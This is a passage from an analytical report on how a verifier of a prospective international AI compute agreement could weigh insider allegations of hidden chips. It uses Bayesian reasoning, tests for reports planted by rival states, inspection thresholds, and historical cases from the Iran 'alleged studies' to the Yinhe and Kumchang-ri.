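|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13% | 2% | 9% |
| 2% | 38% | 9% | 29% |
| 10% | 77% | 36% | 69% |

The starting probability matters as much as anything the verifier learns later, and nobody knows what it would be under an AI agreement. The verifier should therefore publish a range and say which inputs it depends on. The probability needed to justify an inspection is a separate decision, because it depends on the harm done by a needless inspection and by a missed violation.

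Mistakes about whether sources are independent can distort the result just as badly. If an ally presented the same meter reading as its own discovery and the verifier counted it again, the probability would rise from 29% to 62% with no new information.

Staff must also count the predictions that fail. If the meter had shown no rise, the ratio would have been 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and the 9% would have dropped to about 2.5%. If five independent predictions each have a 20% chance of coming true at an innocent site, there is a 67% chance that at least one will, so an analyst who reported only the predictions that came true would make most innocent sites look suspicious.

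A rival state can make the meter reading less useful by choosing its target carefully. Suppose it already knows which sites have had odd power rises, and picks one of those for 60% of its planted reports. Of the 6% chance of a false report, 5 points come from planting, so the chance of finding a rise after a false report is no longer 20% but

(1 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.6) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.53

The ratio drops from 4 to 1.5, so the probability rises only from 9% to about 13%. The verifier should therefore give more weight to records that a rival state would have had trouble seeing.

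### How the IAEA weighed the Iran documents

The IAEA has had to corroborate an allegation like this on a much larger scale. In 2005 it learned that a member state had obtained more than a thousand pages of documents, including letters, reports and engineering drawings. They seemed to come from a secret Iranian programme to process uranium, test explosives and fit a new payload to the Shahab-3 missile. The agency called them the "alleged studies". In 2008 Iran confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations in the documents but dismissed the documents as forgeries.

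The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) explains in an annex why the agency found its information "overall, credible". More than ten states had provided material, including financial records and details of purchases and travel. The agency had its own satellite images and had interviewed people involved, including a leading figure in the smuggling network that had supplied Iran. It also considered what Iran had admitted. All of this broadly agreed on technical details, names and dates. The agency had also questioned the state that supplied the documents about its forensic tests and sources.

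That is a serious effort, but the ten states may not be independent sources, because intelligence services share reports. The annex calls the sources independent without explaining how the agency established this. Consistent names and dates also don't rule out forgery, since a well-informed forger would aim for them.

The agency had better evidence that a foreign explosives expert was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, which it verified by three separate routes, including a meeting with him. Iran later confirmed that he was there until 2001 but said he worked on nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that can be made with explosives. The three routes did not establish what he was working on.

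Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer and former IAEA director, called the alleged studies "pretty well-sourced" in The Real News Network's interview *Robert Kelley*, but he objected to the evidence that weapons work had continued after 2003. In an article on the website of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, he counted only three such items with recent dates. For two of them, the IAEA named no source beyond "two Member States".

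The third item concerned a device for starting a nuclear chain reaction and matched a two-page paper the IAEA had received in 2009. ElBaradei, then director general, had rejected that paper because it had no date, no markings and no clear source or chain of custody. Its language suggested that the writer was not a native Farsi speaker. The paper reminded Kelley of forged papers from 1995 about Iraq's nuclear programme, which the IAEA had exposed through similar errors. He also offered a possible defence: somebody had reportedly retyped the Iranian paper to hide information. That could explain the missing markings, but retyping would also have removed much of what an examiner needs.

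Other critics thought the alleged studies themselves were forged. In Truthout's *Exclusive Report*, the journalist Gareth Porter pointed out that drawings from 2003 showed the Shahab-3's old cone-shaped warhead, although a missile specialist told him that Iran must have begun designing a replacement by 2002. Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's former head of safeguards, replied that the people who made the drawings did not work with the missile programme. Porter answered that the documents included a letter from the project's leader asking a missile manufacturer for data.

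Porter also found that Iran's civilian nuclear agency had assigned one of the project numbers in 1999, more than two years before the weapons programme supposedly began. Heinonen said he did not remember the dates. This casts doubt on the documents, but the military might have taken over a civilian project and kept its number. According to the 2011 annex, the company involved worked for both.

The documents also lacked security markings. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) quotes an IAEA official as saying this was "not a killer argument", since the states that supplied the documents might say they had removed the markings. An unaltered original would have shown whether there had been any markings to remove.

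Four years later, the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reported that Iran had confirmed much of the information about who organised the work. Inspectors had also visited two workshops named in the alleged studies and found that they matched their descriptions. This is only modest support, because a forger with good sources in Iran would have used real workshops. The agency had received nothing new on several other subjects, and it now considered one sign of work on the chain-reaction device weaker than before. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort until the end of 2003 and continued some work afterwards, but that none of it had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills.

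Kelley, in *IAEA*, complained that the agency still had not explained how it tested what anonymous states told it. His main example was a steel chamber for explosive tests that Iran had supposedly installed at the Parchin military site. SIPRI's *Cutting Through the Fog on Possible Military Dimensions to Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2016) also traces the claim to anonymous states. The chamber's supposed dimensions matched a design in a book by the foreign expert, but according to Kelley the relevant passage was six sentences long and did not say that anyone had built the chamber. Anyone inventing a chamber could have read the same book, so the match was not independent support.

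Inspectors did not get into the building until September 2015, more than three years after asking. They found no chamber. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for explosives, but samples showed no trace of these chemicals. That counts against Iran's explanation, though it doesn't show what the building was for. Satellite images showed that while the inspectors waited, Iran had refurbished the building, demolished five structures nearby and scraped the ground. *Shooting at a Phantom?* (Kelley, 2012) interpreted the digging as preparation for new construction. Whatever Iran's reason, the agency said the work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything there.

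Better evidence came in 2018, when Israel announced that it had taken about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files from a warehouse in Tehran. In *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019) describe how Israeli officials briefed them on the material. The group had no authentication experts or Farsi speakers with them and could not be certain the material was genuine, but its detail and its fit with public records convinced them. They concluded that Iran had got further than the IAEA thought in 2015. A sceptic could reply that a forger can also consult public records, and that Porter had already named Israel as the likely source of the earlier documents.

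What inspectors find in the ground is much harder to fake. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three sites that Iran had not declared, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). One was Marivan, where the agency now believes Iran tested four full-scale implosion systems in 2003. Kelley had doubted the Marivan allegation in 2015, partly because the agency had turned down an invitation to go there. Albright's institute has argued for years that Iran had a weapons programme, but its account agrees with the IAEA text quoted in *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (The Jakarta Post, 2025), which describes an "undeclared structured nuclear program" lasting until the early 2000s.

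Iran blamed the contamination on sabotage or another malicious act. If that were the whole explanation, someone would have had to contaminate several sites before inspectors arrived, and Iran's clearing of those sites would have to be a coincidence.

The particles are strong evidence that the programme existed before 2004, but they don't authenticate each page of the alleged studies or resolve Kelley's objections about later work. The first of these samples also came about 14 years after the agency first saw the documents, and a verifier looking for a six-day training run would need to get into the building far sooner.

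### Supermicro: seventeen sources and no specimen

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on motherboards made for Supermicro, an American server company. The boards had supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The magazine relied on 17 unnamed sources.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Supermicro later announced that an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards.

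Readers couldn't tell how many of the seventeen sources had seen a board, how many had only read about one in a briefing, or whether they had all heard about it from the same investigation. Joe Fitzpatrick, one of the few named experts, added to the doubt. He said he had explained to a reporter how such an implant might work in theory, and was uneasy when the published details closely matched his explanation. If the reporter had described Fitzpatrick's ideas to other sources and they had agreed, they would have been partly repeating what the reporter had told them.

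The companies' denials are stronger evidence than a government's bare denial, since listed companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors. The lack of a specimen also weakens the allegation, because many people who own such servers could have looked for one. Neither disproves a small operation whose victims kept the boards secret, but a verifier should still ask for one of the motherboards, even with 17 unnamed sources.

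### Pangu: one anonymous account and a public model

In July 2025 a research group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of basing its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei had published Pangu's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone could test the claim. HonestAGI compared how widely the weights were spread in each layer of the two models. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), the patterns had a correlation of 0.927 (1 would be a perfect match), while similar models usually stay below 0.7.

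Within days, somebody who claimed to work at Huawei posted an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The writer alleged that one team had repeatedly presented competitors' trained models as its own, and had deliberately trained on bad data to remove traces of Qwen. The writer had heard about the removal from colleagues. Huawei denied building Pangu by further training another company's model, but said it had used some open-source code, which it called normal practice.

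The two accusations support each other less than they seem to. HonestAGI's analysis was already public, so an impostor could have written the alleged insider's story to fit it. The analysis does more to support the story, because it relies on weights that Huawei published and an outsider could not have changed.

The 0.927 correlation is strong evidence of copying only if unrelated models rarely score that high. If the spread of the weights tends to grow from the first layer to the last in most models, any two of them will show a high correlation. Critics on GitHub reported values above 0.8 for other pairs from different companies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of copied models would score above 0.9. The likelihood ratio would be 80 if 1% of unrelated pairs also scored that high, but only 4, the same as for the power meter, if 20% did.

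That dispute is easier to settle than the one over Supermicro, because a critic can repeat the test with only public models and a computer. Under the MIRI draft, a verifier could use a similar method if an insider reported that a laboratory had secretly given an old model more training than the agreement allows. The verifier should first try the method on many models whose history it knows, including some that share code but not weights, and set the threshold before it sees the suspect model.

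## Test whether a rival state planted the report

An intelligence service could recruit a real employee, steal genuine emails and choose a hall whose power use has already jumped. The engineer's report of 2,000 unregistered chips could then be false and still pass checks of identity, signatures and meter readings. The verifier also has to ask which states would benefit from the report and whether one of them could have arranged it. No AI treaty has been in force, so nobody has planted a report under one, and any account of the incentives is based on reasoning, not past cases.

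### What a state could gain or lose

The most obvious thing a rival could gain from a planted report is information about the accused site. Inspectors looking for hidden chips would see the hall's layout, cooling and network, and some of them might pass what they saw to a rival government. Even a visit that revealed nothing would use up the verifier's time. If the verifier can carry out ten inspections a year, four planted reports could leave only six for other sites, including the rival's own hidden cluster. A state that wants to leave the agreement could also use the allegation to shift the blame for its exit, though it could probably leave without a pretext.

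In the most damaging plan, the rival state wants the deception to be exposed. It gets the verifier to endorse a false report, then leaks proof that the report was false. Governments will then be slower to believe the next report, which may be true and about the rival itself. The host state could do something similar. If it is hiding chips in one city, it could send a false report about another, let inspectors find an empty hall, and demand an apology.

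A planter therefore loses little if people only learn that the report was false. It loses much more if somebody traces the report back to it. Other states might retaliate, perhaps with planted reports of their own, and would doubt its later accusations even when they were true. Planting is worthwhile if

*p* × *G* > *q* × *C*

where *p* is the chance that the report has its intended effect, *G* is the gain, *q* is the chance that somebody traces it and *C* is the cost of that. Suppose that exposure would hurt ten times as much as success would help. A report with a 30% chance of working is then worth planting only if the chance of being traced is below 3%. If a single anonymous message leads straight to an inspection, the chance of success might be 90%, and the state could accept a 9% risk.

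| Feature of the agreement | Likely effect on planting |
|---|---|
| One anonymous report is enough for an inspection | Encourages it, because the report is likely to work and hard to trace |
| The rival's own experts inspect, with few restrictions | Encourages it, because they can learn more |
| The verifier can make only a few inspections a year | Encourages it, because each wasted visit matters more |
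| The verifier needs an interview and outside records first | Discourages it, because the report is less likely to work and easier to trace |
| Neutral inspectors work under managed access, which shields unrelated secrets | Discourages it, because there is less to learn |
| There are many parties, not two | Unclear: there are more suspects, and a third state could set two others against each other |

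Planting a report would most likely be worthwhile under an agreement that let a rival's experts enter a building because of an anonymous report. It would seldom be worthwhile if the verifier questioned sources, looked for outside records and sent neutral inspectors. The MIRI draft, which leaves "credible information" undefined, falls somewhere between these two cases. Because insiders' reports would go to both Washington and Beijing, either government could plant one and then read what genuine insiders had said about the same site.

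This assumes that governments calculate sensibly, which they don't always do.

### The germ-warfare charges of 1952

On 22 February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea accused the United States of dropping insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. China backed the charge two days later and soon alleged that 448 American aircraft had spread germs over its northeast in less than a week. The charge was not absurd, because Japan had used germ weapons in China during the Second World War and the United States had protected the officers responsible in return for their research.

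The accusers also had insiders. Captured American airmen, who had flown missions, confessed to dropping germ bombs. They retracted their confessions after their release, but people who believe the charges say they did so under threat of court martial. The airmen had real access, but each time they spoke, they were under the control of a government with an interest in what they said.

China and North Korea turned down offers by the World Health Organization and the Red Cross to investigate. In *Deceiving the Deceivers*, Weathersby describes Soviet records in which a deputy foreign minister sought a way to fend off the Red Cross before North Korea had asked for help with a reply. A commission led by the British scientist Joseph Needham did visit, at the invitation of a Soviet front organisation, and endorsed the charges in a 669-page report. Leitenberg (2016) says in *China's False Allegations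 of the Use of Biological Weapons* that the commission did no field investigation of its own and accepted what its hosts showed it.

In 1998 a Japanese newspaper published excerpts from 12 Soviet documents. In them, Soviet officials describe helping the North Koreans prepare two false infection sites for visiting delegations and setting off explosions to frighten one delegation into leaving. In May 1953, two months after Stalin died, the Soviet government told Mao Zedong that the accusations were "fictitious".

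Endicott and Hagerman (1998), in *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era 'Documents'*, don't think this settles the matter. The documents were handwritten copies, and nobody had disclosed where in the archive they came from. Most of the statements were written for Lavrenti Beria, a contender for Stalin's job who was trying to ruin a rival. Two faked sites don't prove that all the others were fake, and Endicott and Hagerman say Chinese army records show plague in 13 places in February and March 1952. Weathersby thinks the documents are genuine but concedes that Soviet security officials often obtained false testimony. She gives more weight to the whole leadership's decision to drop the campaign. Endicott and Hagerman answer that Soviet delegates repeated the charge at the UN that October.

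Later evidence mostly supports fabrication. Leitenberg cites a Soviet register, obtained in 2016, that lists the germ-warfare charges among the subjects the leadership discussed on 24 April 1953, as the copied documents had indicated. That confirms the meeting but not the details of the faked sites. The memoir of Wu Zhili, who ran the health service of the Chinese forces in Korea, is stronger evidence. In the memoir, published in 2013 after his death, Wu calls the affair a "false alarm". His laboratory found no plague or cholera, and one of his assistants had to make a five-day trip to fetch plague cultures.

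CounterPunch (2021) defends the charges by citing 28 American intelligence documents based on intercepted messages, in which Chinese and North Korean units reported germ attacks. The messages suggest that many soldiers believed the attacks were happening. But Wu recalls that every unit had received an early telegram with orders to report anything similar, so units would have sent such messages whether or not the attacks were real.

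The case for fabrication is much stronger, but it doesn't show how the affair began. Weathersby thinks nervous commanders blamed American planes for real epidemics, and that Mao continued the accusations after learning of the mistake. Leitenberg thinks someone may have planned the deception from the start. If Weathersby is right, an honest error became a deception once a government found it useful. A verifier should therefore judge the engineer's first message separately from any supporting evidence that turns up later.

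### The anonymous "American scientist"

In July 1983, the pro-Soviet New Delhi newspaper *Patriot* printed an anonymous letter from a "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". The writer claimed that American experts had developed the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland, and that experiments in Pakistan could soon bring it to India. Geissler and Sprinkle note in *Disinformation squared* that the letter got some facts about America's germ-weapons history right and others wrong. Readers could check that history, but because the letter was anonymous they could not question its writer.

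In September 1985 the KGB, the Soviet security service, asked Bulgarian intelligence to help spread the story abroad. In its telegram, which the Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"* reproduces in part, the KGB cited "facts" from the Indian press. If the KGB had planted the letter, it was deliberately creating circular reporting by citing its own invention as outside support. History News Network's *Lessons From Operation 'Denver,' the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* says the campaign probably began in 1983 but treats the 1985 telegram as the earliest conclusive evidence. Russian intelligence acknowledged the KGB's role in 1992.

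Historians still disagree about who did what. Two former officers of the Stasi, East Germany's security service, claimed much of the credit. The Wilson Center article describes the Stasi as a partner in the campaign, but Geissler and Sprinkle (2019), in *Were our critics right about the Stasi?*, call its efforts "late, limited, inept, and inconsequential". They conclude that Jakob Segal, the biologist who made the story sound scientific, acted without direction from either service. So a man who believed the story may have done the most to make it plausible.

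Even the letter has a poor chain of custody. When a reporter asked Patriot for a copy in 1986, the editor offered to search the files but never supplied one, and a British newspaper wrote that Patriot had not published the letter. Geissler and Sprinkle eventually got a copy with a handwritten date from an American official. A claim that a state planted a report needs the same checks as the report itself, particularly when it comes from a former spy who wants credit for the operation.

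The United States responded to the campaign by withholding cooperation on AIDS research, and in 1987 leading Soviet scientists disowned the story. Genetic studies have since traced the main strain of HIV to a chimpanzee virus that infected a human around 1908, long before anyone could engineer a virus.

### Russia's complaint in 2022

In 2022, Russia openly accused Ukraine of running military biological programmes with American support. The US and Ukraine acknowledged that the US Defense Department had funded Ukrainian laboratories, but described the work as disease control and the safe storage of dangerous germs. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so Russia called a formal meeting of the convention's members in September and then asked the UN Security Council to investigate. According to Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations*, no state had made such a request before.

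Russia supported its complaint with a 310-page document. A UN disarmament official told the Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine (United Nations). On 2 November, Russia's resolution calling for an investigation received two of the nine votes it needed, from Russia and China. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained (Lederer (2022)).

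Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, said that Western countries had shown "that the law does not apply to them" (The New Daily (2022)). He had a point about the procedure, because a convention that allows complaints isn't much use if nobody investigates them. But the proposed commission would have consisted of the Council's 15 members, so Russia would have helped judge its own accusation. The commission would also have reported to a conference that opened 26 days after the vote.

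Lentzos calls the complaint part of a years-long campaign, but nobody outside the Russian government can prove that Russia's leaders disbelieved it. Either way, it seems to have done Russia little harm. Ten countries abstained on whether to investigate, and since nobody tested the 310 pages, Russian officials could go on citing them. If exposure would hurt a state only twice as much as success would help it, a planted report with a 30% chance of working is worth trying whenever the chance of being traced is below 15%.

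### Yellow Rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies were using fungal poisons in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people sick and killed some. The first physical sample was a leaf and a piece of stem from Cambodia, in which a university laboratory had found the toxins.

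Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues examined yellow spots from the alleged attacks and found mostly pollen, much of it digested. They concluded that the spots came from wild honeybees, whose droppings sometimes fall in showers. U.S. Army and British laboratories tested many more samples without finding the toxins. When American officials re-interviewed refugees who had described attacks, some refugees changed their accounts or turned out to be repeating what others had told them.

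Some good arguments still support the accusation. Bee droppings don't explain the illnesses, and toxins can break down before a sample reaches a laboratory. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer re-examined the declassified evidence in 2007 and concluded that it supported the reports of chemical attacks. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation. Bee droppings explain the spots well, but that can't prove that no attack took place anywhere.

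There is little evidence that Haig's officials knew the charge was false. They seem to have believed frightened witnesses and announced a conclusion before other laboratories had repeated the test. The charge must have looked planted to Soviet officials, because the United States had an obvious motive to embarrass its adversary.

### Douma: real dissent in a rival's hands

A state can also damage a verifier without inventing a source. In April 2018, a suspected chemical attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, a rebel-held Syrian town. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the ban on such weapons, reported in March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine.

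That May, an internal engineering assessment appeared on the website of a group of British academics. Its author, an inspector named Ian Henderson, thought the two gas cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from aircraft, which would point to the rebels. Another member of the team, known as "Alex", reportedly said most colleagues thought the OPCW's findings "scientifically impoverished, procedurally irregular and possibly fraudulent". Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) points out that Alex's supporters treated these claims as fact for several weeks before anyone published a document to support them. Four of the first six documents concerned an interim report, not the final one (Al-Bab).

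Russia invited Henderson to address Security Council members in January 2020. According to a summary that Russia circulated (United Nations (2020)), he said he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard. His doubts seem to have been sincere and the documents were real, so a test for planted sources would have found nothing.

The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said the final report left out Henderson's assessment because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's remit (SABC News). Critics reasonably asked the OPCW to publish the outside engineers' assessments it had relied on instead of Henderson's (*How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*). The OPCW's deputy head, working with two outside investigators, led an inquiry into the leak (Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General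 at the Briefing*). *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) criticized the inquiry for dealing with confidentiality and ignoring what the two men had said.

The OPCW has the better case on the substance. Independent experts reviewed the leaked papers and found that the papers did not undermine the final report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. After the Syrian government fell, medics who had treated the victims told the news agency AFP that officials had pressured them into denying the attack.

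An AI verifier will have dissenters too, and some of them will be right. It should publish serious internal objections to its findings and explain why it rejected them. A leak would then reveal much less, and outsiders could judge the argument for themselves.

### Four checklists

Intelligence analysts have a set of questions for suspected deception. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits them to Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst, and lists them in four groups with the acronyms MOM, POP, MOSES and EVE. In the engineer's case, the answers might be as follows.

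| Checklist | What the analyst asks | The engineer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means (MOM) | Who gains if we believe this? Could they reach us, and could they produce the evidence? | A rival would get inspectors into the building. Anyone can use the channel, and a capable service could recruit an employee or steal emails. |
| Past opposition practices (POP) | Has this state done such things before? Does this case fit its methods? | There is no record under an AI treaty. Some states have used false witnesses elsewhere, as in the Storm-1516 videos. |
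| Manipulability of sources (MOSES) | Could someone control or mislead the source? | The engineer wants asylum, and heard about 220 of the 250 servers from a colleague. |
| Evaluation of evidence (EVE) | Does the key evidence hold up? Do independent sources agree? | The power meter fits, but a rival might have chosen the hall for that reason. Serial numbers and a foreign supplier's records would be harder to arrange. |

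An analyst can learn almost nothing about this particular engineer from the answers about motive and past practice. Even a true report of a violation benefits the host's rivals, so they nearly always have a motive. Yellow Rain and the AIDS letter would both have looked suspicious on that list, although Yellow Rain was probably a sincere error and the AIDS letter a deliberate lie.

The questions about manipulation are more useful because they suggest something to investigate. The engineer might be honest and still deliver a planted report if a rival had recruited the colleague who described the other 220 servers. The verifier should ask how that conversation began, who first suggested contacting the verifier and who supplied the inventory list. It should also find out whether the engineer has debts, or relatives whom another government could threaten. A real whistleblower may have both, so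 finding either is a reason to look further but not to dismiss the report.

Analysts should ask the same questions about the host state, because the laboratory could have fed the engineer a fake to expose it later.

Even if the verifier finds that a foreign intelligence service helped the engineer, the chips could still be there. A service that had secretly learned of a real violation might pass the information through an insider to protect its own source. That may be how Iranian exiles were able to announce the Natanz plant, which was real, in 2002. Evidence of foreign help should lower the verifier's trust in anything the service could have supplied, but not in records it couldn't have tampered with.

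### Good plants and suspicious analysts

A competent intelligence service knows these questions too, so it will choose a source with no visible link to it and avoid methods it has used before. How much should the verifier's confidence rise when it finds no sign of outside control?

The power meter example used invented figures, in which 2% of sites hide a cluster and rivals plant most of the false reports. With those figures, before any checks, about 76% of reports would be planted, 15% would be errors or inventions, and 9% would be true. Suppose a background investigation finds signs of outside control in 20% of planted sources and wrongly finds them in 1% of the others.

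| Result of the investigation | Planted | Error or invention | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of control | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| No signs of control | 71% | 18% | 11% |

Signs that a rival state controls the source would nearly settle whether the report was planted. Finding none would barely lower the probability that it was, so the verifier should not call a source "cleared" for passing this test. The high starting share of planted reports is only an assumption, and if few reports are planted, the same investigation would matter much less.

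Too much suspicion is just as dangerous. When Wu Zhili reported in 1952 that he could find no evidence of germ warfare, his commander called him an American agent. The CIA made a similar mistake with Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964. Some of its officers decided that Moscow had sent him, and the agency kept him in solitary confinement for much of the next few years. In later reviews, the CIA judged him genuine, although a few of the officers involved never agreed.

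An analyst who suspects a plant can make any evidence fit that suspicion. They can dismiss the engineer's story as coached if it is detailed and as invented if it is vague, and if the meter supports the report, they can say the rival knew about the meter. CIA analysts made the same mistake when they took an empty site in Iraq as proof of concealment. A state that is really hiding chips has an incentive to encourage this reasoning.

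An analyst who suspects that a rival planted the report should write down what the rival would have had to do and what traces that would have left. If the rival stole the emails, for example, the laboratory's mail logs may show an intrusion. If it recruited the colleague, the colleague may refuse to meet the verifier or may know nothing beyond what the engineer said. The analyst should also name a result that would count against planting, such as a live reply from one of the unregistered chips whose serial number matches a chip that the manufacturer sold to the host. If no possible result would change the analyst's mind, the verifier should give the suspicion no weight.

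## Decide whether the allegation justifies an inspection

A verifier never has to be certain before it acts, and it can do a good deal before sending inspectors. With the invented figures used earlier, the chance of 2,000 unregistered chips is 29%, given the engineer's report and an unexplained rise on the power meter. Whether 29% is high enough to act on depends on what the verifier wants to do next.

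### Six responses, from mildest to strongest

Stronger responses can settle more, but they also tell the host state more about who talked.

| Response | What it can settle | What the host learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hold and watch, using the verifier's own meter and foreign suppliers' records | Whether outside evidence fits the claim | Nothing, unless a supplier talks |
| Ask the host for clarification | Whether there is an innocent explanation | That the verifier has doubts; a detailed question also shows what the source knows |
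| Interview staff | Who else has seen the racks | Which subjects interest the verifier |
| Request records | Whether purchases and deliveries match the register | Which documents the verifier wants, and so perhaps which ones leaked |
| Visit under managed access | Whether the racks are in the hall | Which rooms the source described |
| Full challenge inspection | The same for the whole site, with the exits watched | The exact accusation, and that somebody found the evidence persuasive |

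The verifier can protect the engineer by asking to inspect more halls than it needs to see. If it visits five, the host can't tell which crew to suspect. Better still, inspectors may already be working in the declared part of the building, and one of them could look into the hall on a routine round.

Asking an accused state for clarification can be the worst choice because it warns the state and gives it time to act. Under the MIRI draft, the state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. That is nearly as long as the chips would need for a banned training run. The verifier should first search its own files for an approved chip transfer, which would clear up an honest mistake without alerting anyone.

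*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a workshop at which 28 specialists worked through a fictional case. They noted that many countries would take an inspection request without private talks beforehand as a "slap in the face", but that such talks might give a violator time to remove the evidence. They favoured talks for minor concerns and going straight to an inspection for serious ones. A hidden cluster of 2,000 chips is a serious concern, so their approach would be to go straight to an inspection.

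### When an inspection is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the chips are there, *B* the benefit of catching a real violation and *C* the cost of a needless inspection. Inspecting brings *B* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If catching a violation is worth nine times what a needless inspection costs, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%.

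| Evidence | Probability | Average result of inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| The report, if rivals plant none | 38% | Gain of 2.8 *C* |
| The report, if rivals plant some | 9% | Loss of 0.1 *C* |
| The same, plus the meter reading | 29% | Gain of 1.9 *C* |

The verifier should inspect in the first and last cases. At 9%, an inspection is close to breaking even, and the verifier should read the meter first because doing so takes only a day and discloses nothing.

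The formula assumes that inspectors always find chips that are there. If they would find them only half the time, because the host might move them first, the threshold doubles to 20%. The 29% probability that the site hides a cluster is still above that. But if only 0.5% of such sites hide a cluster, instead of the 2% assumed earlier, the probability falls to 9% and the verifier should hold off on inspecting.

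Governments will also disagree about *B* and *C*, depending on whether they fear a missed violation or a false accusation more. If *B* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1%, which almost any report would pass, but it rises to 50% if the two are equal. The parties should argue about this ratio while negotiating the treaty, because after an accusation each will choose the ratio that suits it.

*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), an economic model of whistleblowing in Britain's health service, assumes that investigating every report would cost more than it brings in. It also assumes that outsiders can confirm the most severe violations whatever colleagues say. A verifier of an AI treaty can't count on that, since a six-day training run could be a very serious violation and leave little evidence.

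### The Yinhe: toys and ballpoint pens

*C* includes much more than the inspectors' time. In late July 1993, American intelligence picked up a report that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) excerpts an interview in which John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalls that officials thought it was "solid gold intelligence". They waited until the ship had left Chinese ports before confronting Beijing, so that nobody could remove the evidence. Beijing denied everything. Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's manifest but could not open it because the crew had packed the containers too tightly.

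American ships and aircraft trailed the Yinhe around the Persian Gulf, and several ports became reluctant to let it dock. Saudi Arabia then offered to act as a neutral third party, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), and Chinese and Saudi officials searched the ship at Dammam with American experts advising. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens. The searchers checked every other container and found no chemicals.

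China demanded a public apology and $13 million. The State Department called the incident "unfortunate" but did not formally apologize, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. The greater harm was to American credibility. Washington had recently imposed sanctions over missile parts that it believed China had sold to Pakistan, and Chinese officials now argued that the same intelligence agencies could be wrong about the missile parts too. Tkacik says that from then on, China brought up the Yinhe whenever the United States claimed to have intelligence.

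Nobody has established what went wrong. Tkacik's colleagues wondered whether China had set them up or they had just been unlucky, and he says they could never tell. Di Hua, a Stanford researcher who had once worked on China's missile programme, offered another explanation. His sources in China told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list but that Chinese customs had blocked the export, according to the Stanford University News Service. If so, the intelligence correctly described a planned shipment that was stopped before it left China.

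Searching the ship may have been justified even though the search found nothing. If officials had good reason to be 80% sure, one such search in five would still find nothing. But they could have avoided much of the harm by keeping the accusation quiet until someone had opened the container.

### Kumchang-ri: the price of an empty tunnel

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. So much excavated soil lay outside that some thought the site could hold a reactor. The United States had no agreed right to go in, so it had to bargain for access. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the North Koreans said they used the site to store food, and they asked for $300 million to let the Americans in.

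They eventually dropped the demand for cash. A team of 14 visited the site from 20 to 22 May 1999, found empty tunnels and concluded that it was not a nuclear facility, according to the State Department account reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team visited a year later and found the site unchanged and still unfinished.

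What the visit cost depends on which food one counts:

- After North Korea granted access, the United States agreed to a project that included 100,000 tons of food and help with growing potatoes, according to the congressional auditors in GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (2000).
- The day before the team arrived in the country, Washington announced a donation of 400,000 tons in answer to a UN appeal, as the Acronym Institute reports.
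- NTI counts 600,000 tons delivered after the inspection, through the UN's World Food Programme and other organisations, and values it at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first asked for.

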